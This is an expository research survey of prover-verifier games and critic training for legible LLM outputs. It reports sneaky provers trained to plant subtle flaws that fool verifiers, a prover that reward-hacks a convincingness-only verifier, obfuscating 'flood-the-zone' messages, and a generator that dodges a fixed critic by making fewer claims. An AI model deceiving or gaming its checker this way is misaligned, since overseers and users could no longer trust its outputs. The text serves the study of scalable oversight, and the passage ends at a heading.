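During training, the verifier's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the true answer, and the prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". They therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Whether this leads to honest proofs depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in the order of commitment and in when the players see the problem.

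If the prover commits first, it does best by sending the verifier uninformative messages, so the rules of the game reward obfuscation. Suppose that half of the true answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the answer and make the verifier 99 percent sure of it each time, the prover's average loss is ½(−log 0.99) + ½(−log 0.01), or about 2.3. If the messages carry no information, the verifier gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation strategy.

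The game works as intended if the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it sees the problem. The players are then at a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader, exactly when they have found a complete and sound way of checking proofs. A verifier with a poor checking rule could always do better by switching to a good one, because the prover would respond with real proofs. If both players commit at the same time, there is still an equilibrium with a good checking rule, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

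In one experiment, a picture made of 10 by 10 red and blue squares contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to say whether the plus was blue. It could see only part of the picture, so the prover sent it coordinates. The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training by recognising some habit in the prover's messages, without checking the picture. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the messages directly to make the verifier answer yes. When the plus was not blue, the verifier rejected every case in the first test and nearly every case in the second, while a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

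Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the correspondence between a game's equilibria and valid proof systems depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day restored the correspondence with a game in which the verifier can question the prover over several rounds and both are scored on the worst case instead of the average.

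Several prover-verifier games have been tested on code, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The verifier had to tell working programs from copies with a subtle bug. The best games made it about 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. However, changing the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline.

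### Helpful and sneaky provers

The fullest test with language models is Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The prover now had to find the answer as well as argue for it. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the right answer, and 0 if it does not. A prover π is checkable by a verifier v under two conditions:

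- Completeness: correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same model family and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness here also requires the prover to be correct. Soundness covers only provers of the same size, architecture and training, because the verifier will receive answers only from such models. Real models cannot meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a prover that was usually correct, and a verifier that usually accepted its correct solutions and withstood a limited set of attacks.

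One model played two provers under different prompts. The helpful prover tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. The sneaky prover tried to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept, and its prompt told it to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The verifier started again from its original weights. It learned to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
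2. The prover also started again from its original weights. It trained by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which no longer changed.
3. The new prover's solutions, helpful and sneaky, joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that fooled one verifier became a training example for the next. The verifier and the prover trained on different problems.

The researchers compared three rewards for the prover. V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is V minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is incorrect and the prover is sneaky.

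| Reward | Solution fits the role | Solution does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-gated convincingness | V | −2 |
| Signed relative convincingness | V′ if positive, otherwise −1 | −V′ if V′ is positive, otherwise −1 |
| Convincingness alone (no roles) | V | V |

The correctness-gated reward is closest to the theory, which requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that does not. The signed reward breaks this rule. For example, if the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.5 below average and a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average, the correct solution earns −1 and the wrong one earns −0.5.

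The signed reward nevertheless worked better, probably because of how it affected the provers' writing styles. Under the correctness-gated reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Because nearly all solutions in one style were right and nearly all in the other were wrong, a verifier could do well by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. Under the signed reward, the two provers became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

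### Training for correctness alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

To measure this, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, and the researchers discarded the data of four who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The contractors judged the original prover's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained for correctness. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games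 improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the latter. The drop in accuracy was largest on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

The time limit probably accounts for part of the drop, since a solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, but length cannot explain the unintelligible passages. The training did not reward the prover for evading a reader, because it included no critic or verifier. Solutions can therefore become hard to read simply because the reward depends only on the final answer. If outputs become hard to read after training against a critic, researchers need a comparison run without one before they can attribute the change to the critic.

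In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less uniform pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for correctness on 40 kinds of task. They removed the final answer from the model's written reasoning and had another model work out the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers agreed. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

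On the tasks where the reasoning ended up vague and had little effect on the answer, the model learned about as well when it trained without writing any reasoning. It had apparently found shortcuts that made the written steps unnecessary, so the reward didn't affect their content. In the grade-school experiment, the solutions became hard to follow in a different way, by growing longer.

### Human accuracy and the legibility tax

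With the verifier in place, the helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent. Over successive rounds, the prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the contractors judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original prover's, although the trained prover was right much more often. No human had rated clarity during training. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

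Sneaky solutions also changed between rounds. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution in the first round stated that five times nine is 36. One in the third round made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then did all the arithmetic correctly and arrived at 75. GPT-4 rated small portions of the solutions, and its ratings fit this pattern. The worst portion of a sneaky solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating of its portions rose, so the flaws were becoming confined to a smaller part of the solution.

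Contractors became less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution instead of 45 seconds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could explain the decline, while any learning from experience would have hidden part of a real one. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

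If the decline is real, the link between small verifiers and people extends to wrong solutions, so those that are harder for a small model to catch are also harder for people to catch. The sneaky prover would then be a useful source of test cases for critics. It would also be a hazard, because the helpful and sneaky provers share one set of weights, so the model that a developer keeps for its clear solutions has also been trained to write misleading ones.

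The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60 percent with the verifier and 80 percent without it.

The tax may be smaller than these figures suggest. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with its problem-solving. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled way to choose when.

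Comparisons of existing models suggest that more accurate models tend to write less legible reasoning, though the tendency is not strong. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening portions of reasoning written by 12 larger open models, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The larger models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with how useful their reasoning was to the small models. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, came eleventh out of twelve for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, came first. The 12 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation does not show that improving one quality worsens the other. The study also tested how well small models could continue a solution, which is a different skill from catching an error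 in one.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a tax on accuracy is avoidable. They added rewards for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that affected the model's answer. Both qualities improved, and accuracy matched that of training for correctness alone. But sufficiency is a weaker target than checkability because it doesn't require soundness. It is measured only by whether a reader reaches the same answer with and without the question, so a clearly written but mistaken argument can score full marks.

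### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the compute used in its initial training. Results were similar for verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's compute. In each round, the helpful prover improved and it became harder for the sneaky prover to succeed.

When the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the prover performed poorly and wrote solutions that were hard to read. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover mostly promised to "define some useful concepts" and gave the father's age as 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to recognise a correct solution however clearly the prover writes it.

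A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the resulting prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. It may also simply be that a verifier that can follow convoluted solutions gives the prover little incentive to write clear ones. The human ratings for this condition come from the flawed pilot study, and the researchers did not rule out that other training settings would have helped the very small and very large verifiers.

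A stronger verifier therefore does not always improve legibility, but it can resist attack better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, which shared no weights with a helpful prover, against the verifier from each round. After the first round, verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood every attack for at least 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack continued to succeed against verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until the fifth round. These tests covered particular attacks with a limited budget, so an attacker who trained for longer might still find a weakness.

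A developer choosing a verifier has to balance resistance to attack against legibility, because the verifier's weakness makes the prover explain its answers.

### Rewarding convincingness alone

In one arm of the study, called Iterative Goodharting, the prover had no roles and its reward was the verifier's score. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. A wrong solution received the same reward as a right one if it was equally convincing to the verifier. This arm is the closest the study comes to training for unimprovability without ground truth.

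The prover learned to exploit the verifier. The researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy on the training problems fell below 20 percent. They then took right and wrong solutions from throughout the run, labelled them using the answer key, and added them to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more training before its accuracy collapsed. Verifiers with between 0.3 and 1 percent of the prover's compute benefited most. Among verifiers up to 1 percent of the prover's size, the larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train against them for 8,000 steps without its accuracy collapsing.

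The protection only partly generalized to sneaky provers trained on the other two rewards. Later verifiers took longer to fool in some of these attacks but not in others. Legibility did not clearly improve either. Contractors judged solutions from three successive rounds about equally well, with no significant difference between rounds. This result also comes from the flawed pilot and covers only one size of verifier, so it does not rule out an effect of convincingness training on legibility.

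The main version of the game used labels both to train the verifier and to set the prover's reward. Iterative Goodharting used them only to train the verifier. Within a single round, the result was ordinary reward hacking. The verifier recovered only because the researchers knew which of the convincing solutions were wrong, so a developer without labels could not have corrected it this way.

### A separate translator

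Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn its solution into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built such a system and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game. It has four parts:

- A solver trains for correctness alone and then stays fixed.
- A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier will accept it, while keeping the solver's final answer.
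- A sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the true answer, and writes a convincing solution with a different answer.
- A verifier trains on labelled solutions from both translators.

The translator does not have to find the right answer, so Kim and Lee removed correctness from the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept a solution if its answer is correct, but the system may sometimes give a wrong answer. In the new definition, completeness is

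if correct(x, τ(s(x))) = 1, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1,

where s is the solver and τ the translator. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every solution with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee proved that the equilibria of this game, with the verifier committing first, are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and both conditions hold.

The solver and the translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the accuracies were:

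| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation reduced accuracy by 0.1 points, while the ordinary game ended 34.7 points below the solver. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game differed from the original in its models, prompts, training algorithm and reward, and they ended it after four rounds. Its prover also had no space to reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the low accuracy. A prover with private reasoning might avoid much of the loss of accuracy without a separate translator.

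There is also little evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not run a study with people. They observed that translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. The models were old and small by 2026 standards.

In the theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for presenting the solver's answer convincingly, even if the answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, it has the same task as the sneaky translator, and only a sound verifier prevents it from succeeding. In the experiment, Kim and Lee penalised convincing translations of wrong answers. But an unconvincing translation lost 2 points, and the normalised scores of four attempts cannot exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer lost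 less than an unconvincing one. The reward therefore did not train the translator to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

### Whether the translation is faithful

Kim and Lee report that the translator was faithful 99.8 percent of the time, where "faithful" means only that its final answer matched the solver's. The prompt supplied that answer and told the translator to end with it, so a high score is weak evidence about anything except whether the translator copied the answer.

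One of their examples shows how little this measure can guarantee. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42, and answered 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gave yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then stated the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translation had the same two steps but answered 126.

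The faithful translation has the right answer, but it omits the one step that separates it from the sneaky version. A reader has to do the addition to see which is correct. Anyone can do that in a problem this easy, but in a harder one the reader might be unable to reconstruct the missing step, and the shorter text would then be harder to check than the solver's original. The verifier in this experiment was trained on whether final answers were right, so its training did not directly reward it for penalising the omission.

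How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the reader only wants to know whether an answer is right, the translator can replace the solver's reasoning with a different valid proof. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which is an account of how the model reached it. A translation may provide legibility without explainability. Someone who wants to know whether the solver used a forbidden shortcut or had a hidden aim would learn little from a proof that another model wrote afterwards.

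Using a separate translator also has an advantage, because it leaves the model's own reasoning alone. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on that reasoning might reduce the model's accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. However, a translator can succeed only if it can find a checkable argument for the answer, and it cannot repair an obfuscated argument.

### The need for correctness labels

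Prover-verifier games require labels showing which answers are correct, whereas unimprovability can be defined and rewarded using only a judge's verdict on an output and a critique. In their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues used the labels to train the verifier to prefer correct solutions and to determine whether the prover had fitted its role. In the decoupled game, they also used the labels to train the solver and to tell the sneaky translator which answer to avoid.

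These labels concern only the final answer, so nobody has to mark the faulty step in a wrong solution or say which of two explanations is clearer. This makes the method cheaper than collecting human ratings of legibility. However, a verifier trained on such labels learns to predict whether the answer is right, which is not quite the same as checking the argument.

Solutions that people can check would be most valuable on problems that have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on varied problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they used a single set of grade-school problems and did not test this. They expected their method to be less relevant to tasks where even a few reliable labels are too expensive to obtain.

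## Critics rewarded for proven flaws or successful repairs

A prover-verifier game requires the developer to know which answers are correct. A developer who doesn't know this can sometimes still check a single claim in an answer, or run a revised program to see whether it works. Several training methods reward a critic only when its objection passes such a check, so a false objection should earn nothing, however persuasive it is.

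### One objection, one check

*RLAC* trains a generator and a critic together, and a validator settles each objection. In the biography experiments, each round of training went as follows:

1. The generator wrote ten biographies of each person.
2. For each biography, the critic picked the sentence it considered most clearly wrong and stated the suspect claim in no more than eight words.
3. The validator confirmed that the claim really appeared in that sentence, then checked it against Wikipedia.
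4. If the claim was false, the critic scored 1 and the generator 0. If it was true, the generator scored 1 and the critic 0. The critic gained nothing by inventing a claim that was not in the text.
5. Both models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes a model more likely to produce the better one. The generator's pairs set biographies that scored 1 against biographies that scored 0. The critic made four attempts per biography, and its pairs set successful attempts against failed ones.

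Suppose a biography of Albert Einstein says he was born in New York City. The critic is rewarded for pointing out that claim but not for casting doubt on his Nobel Prize, because the validator checks whether the disputed claim is true and ignores the critic's argument.

For programs, the critic supplies only an input that it predicts will make the program fail. The validator runs both the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results, so the critic doesn't need to work out the correct output. In the star-network example, naming the case of two arms of length one would have been enough, and the critic's wrong answer of 4 would not have mattered.

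A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that did very well on the existing tests. The same model was the generator in one of the two coding experiments. If the reference solution and the generator's program share a mistake, their results agree and the validator clears the program.

### Biographies and programs

The biography experiments measured FactScore, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tested on 50 people:

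| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Training with the critic took 5.7 times fewer checks than a method that verifies every claim, and it gave a slightly higher score because the model made fewer errors, although verifying every claim produced slightly more correct claims. FactScore dipped to 0.641 early in training because the critic had not yet learned to find real errors. The validator and the final test both relied on FactScore, so the experiment could not have detected any weakness in it.

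On programming, the researchers compared the method with training on the full set of existing tests. One model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with the critic and to 52.3 with the full tests. The other model's rose from 55.1 to 56.6 with the critic and to 55.9 with the full tests. The critic's advantage was small, but training with it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

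### Escape by saying less

To test whether the critic has to keep learning, the researchers repeated both experiments with a fixed critic. On programming, the generator's score rose from 91.5 percent to 93.3 percent with the learning critic and to 92.1 percent with the fixed one. These figures are consistent with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, on which the 1.2-point gap between the two results would be two problems.

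The change in the critic's success rate is more informative. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the learning critic's stayed above 39 percent. The fall probably wasn't just due to programs having fewer bugs, because the generator facing the learning critic improved more, yet its bugs remained easier to find. According to *RLAC*, the fixed critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator avoided them by simplifying or cutting its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

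For biographies, the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model puts numbers on this escape:

| Critic | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Training against the fixed critic produced a higher FactScore than training against the learning critic, but the resulting generator made fewer correct claims than the original model, and about a third fewer claims in total. It had also become harder to criticise. About 81 percent of the claims that the fixed critic flagged were true, compared with about 60 percent for the learning critic after 16 rounds. The generator dropped most of its errors, but part of its success against the critic came from making fewer claims.

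The rules of the game let the generator leave information out, because the critic has to cite a claim in the text and can never win by pointing out an omission. The instruction to write eight sentences stops the generator from shortening a biography to one line, but the generator can still put less into each sentence.

Other work on factual accuracy has found the same problem in training without a critic. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure of models trained to avoid errors. To counter this, the researchers rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but they still had to trade the number of claims against accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for factual precision tends to make answers shorter and less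 detailed. It also warns that rewarding detail can lead a model to write detailed, accurate answers that have little to do with the question.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found such padding when they retrained models with five published methods. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, and 36 percent of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. They did not test the adversarial critic, but they list FactScore among the measures that credit irrelevant claims.

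### Rewarding successful repairs

A developer can also reward a critic for suggesting changes that work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A generator whose weights are frozen then revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares several critiques of the same program, so the critic learns which advice works best for that program.

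On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the generator solved 7.88 percent of the problems on its own. One round of advice from the trained critic raised this to 11.76 percent, and five rounds raised it to 16.24 percent. One round of advice from an untrained copy of the same model raised it only to 8.36 percent. The trained critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, which went from 20.61 to 25.45 percent after five rounds. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

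Much of the benefit came from breaking fewer working programs. After the critic had trained on example critiques but before reinforcement learning, its advice repaired 3.52 percent of all programs and broke 3.03 percent. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 4.73 percent and broke 0.85 percent. Revisions also changed the original code more than when the untrained model criticised its own work. A critic that can prompt large changes is more likely to get a program out of a local optimum, where no small edit helps.

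Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a weakness in rewards that depend only on the revision. They trained critics on grade-school mathematics with three such rewards:

| First answer → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra credit for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

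Critics trained with the rewards in the first two columns became too conservative. They seldom spoiled right answers, but they did not get much better at having wrong ones fixed. Critics given extra credit for repairs became too aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. Each critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

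The rewards in the table may explain this. The first two differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critic cannot affect, so they create the same incentives. Suppose an objection turns half of all wrong answers right and half of all right answers wrong. Under these two rewards, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. The generator was right about two thirds of the time, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best never to object. With extra credit for repairs, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward unless the critic is more than 83 percent sure that the answer is right.

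Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 1 if the revision is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 percent alone, 53.9 percent with a critic trained by the CTRL method, and 58.4 percent with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.2 percent of the time, against 71.4 percent for the CTRL critic.

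Results from Xie and colleagues fit this finding. Their reinforcement learning made the critic's advice much more useful but raised the macro-F1 of its verdicts only from 68.6 to 69.1. CTRL stops revising a program once the critic calls it correct, so a flawed program can become "unimprovable" because the critic misjudged it.

### Critics for tasks without an answer key

Both of these methods need tests or an answer key. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains critics for creative writing and research reports, which have neither. A judge model reads the task, first draft, critique and revision, and scores the whole process from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the task. This score is the critic's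 reward. The critic and the generator train in turns, and the generator learns by DPO from revisions that a judge preferred to the first drafts.

After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter generator's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, had risen from 72.33 to 76.72. A critic of the same size trained for only one round brought the generator to 75.96. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters brought it to 75.41, and a critic rewarded only for preferred revisions brought it to 75.63. These differences are small, but a majority of three human annotators preferred the three-round version's writing to the single-round version's on 36 of 50 prompts, and preferred the single-round version's on 5.

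In this method, no external check confirms the objection, so persuasion may matter again. The judge reads the critique and might give credit for advice that only sounds sensible. The researchers had a second model, from another company, grade 800 of the revisions. The two judges agreed on the best of four candidates for 89.5 percent of prompts. The rankings are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, though both judges could share a weakness.

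### Weak critics and stronger generators

A critic can suggest something worth checking even if it is less capable than the generator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one, a method they call on-policy critique distillation. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers keep a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. They then train the strong model, without showing it the critique, to match the word-by-word probabilities it produces when it sees the critique.

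This method filters critiques and does not reward the critic. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.60 to 68.74 percent on IFEval, an instruction-following test. On GPQA, a science benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.22 to 42.67 percent. The second result is weaker evidence because it is the best of ten training epochs on only 121 questions, and accuracy had fallen to 39.26 percent by the last epoch.

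Jin and colleagues also tested critiques without training the strong model. Critiques that had previously turned a right answer wrong helped much less than good ones. On GPQA, with 16 attempts per question, the strong model did slightly worse with the bad critiques than with none. The filter is therefore important, and the researchers need the correct answers to apply it, even though the weak critic can work without them.

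### When the improvements stop

A critic of this kind eventually stops producing improvements. This may be because the output is good, because the critic has run out of useful objections even though flaws remain, or because the generator can't carry out the advice.

Generators often fail to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models attempted problems, received feedback from a model with nearly complete access to the correct answers, and tried again, but their accuracy levelled off below the target. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to use the feedback, not because the feedback was poor.

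Better critiques can be harder to use. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one. A judge rated the larger critic's critiques slightly higher, but the 8-billion-parameter generator followed them slightly less closely. For one martial-arts story, the smaller critic asked for a rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator added both. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the generator adopted only fragments of it. The score for how well the revision followed the critique dropped from 8.75 to 3.50 out of 10.

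Average quality can also level off while individual outputs keep changing. Xie and colleagues described repeated revision with two probabilities: s, that a right answer stays right, and f, that a wrong answer gets fixed. If both stay constant, the share of right answers settles at

f ÷ (1 − s + f).

With the values used to simulate a weak critic, s = 0.7 and f = 0.15, the share of correct answers settles at one third. With those for a strong critic, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it settles at three quarters. At these levels the critic breaks as many answers as it fixes, so the share stops changing, but any particular answer may still be improvable.

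An improvement also does not prove that the critique caused it, because a second attempt may help by itself. In one test with the actor-conditioned critic, revision added 2.78 points on WritingBench when each draft came with its own critique, 0.97 with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique and 0.55 with a critique of a different draft. About a third of the gain would therefore have come from trying again.

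The share can be larger for strong models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) put known problems into responses and asked models to improve them. A large model resolved 86.3 percent of the problems without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. A small model resolved 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with it.

An experiment on tasks with an answer key could separate these explanations. Suppose a critic can no longer improve 100 answers, and the key shows that 60 of them are right. Researchers could have a critic that has seen the correct answers critique the other 40, then let the same generator revise them. If the generator fixes 15, the original critic was probably the obstacle in those cases. The researchers could then give a stronger generator the remaining 25 answers with the same critiques. If it fixes 18, the advice was probably sound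 and the original generator could not carry it out. This would leave 7 cases unexplained. Both generators would also need a run without critiques, since they might fix some answers on a second attempt anyway.

In a related test, Xi and colleagues told the system whether each first answer was right, so the critic only had to give advice. Every critic then led to better results, which means some of the earlier failures had come from poor verdicts rather than poor advice.

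### Where no check exists

External validation works only for objections that can be checked. Neither Wikipedia nor a test run can settle whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is promising. Training on bad checks can also make a model worse. In *RLAC*, replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones lowered FactScore from 0.619 to 0.607, below the untrained model's score.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, tried the adversarial critic on tasks that have no external checker, using a frozen copy of the model as the validator. The tasks were to work out people's intentions, feelings, humour and preferences. The version with the critic gained 1.50 points on intentions, 2.29 on feelings and 10.55 on preferences, but lost 1.15 on humour. On intentions and feelings, the researchers got slightly better results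 by just asking the frozen model whether each answer was right. The large gain was on preferences, where the evidence is often stated outright in an earlier conversation, so the validator could look it up.

In Ong and colleagues' own method, the frozen model checks many pieces of evidence for and against rival answers. On feelings and humour, where there were two possible labels, verdicts based on one piece of evidence were right 54 and 56 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 69 and 66 percent for verdicts based on twelve. When the validator is a fallible model, a single upheld objection may therefore be only slightly more informative than a coin flip.

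## Debate training when a judge decides

On many tasks no tool can check an objection, so the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic. The critic then gets the same reward for a false objection that convinces the judge as for pointing out a real flaw. Whether training still improves the generator depends on whether the critic can more easily find real flaws or invent convincing false ones, and on how well the judge can tell them apart.

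*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt at such training. Two copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percent. But because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

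In three experiments from 2026, the generator chose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues trained Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Another group ran a smaller experiment with Qwen models, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection instead of training.

| | DeepMind experiment | Qwen experiment | Arcadia experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
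| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Harder problems from MATH | Programs, grid puzzles, formal proofs |

None of the judges learned during the experiments, and none saw an answer key.

### Tracking the judge

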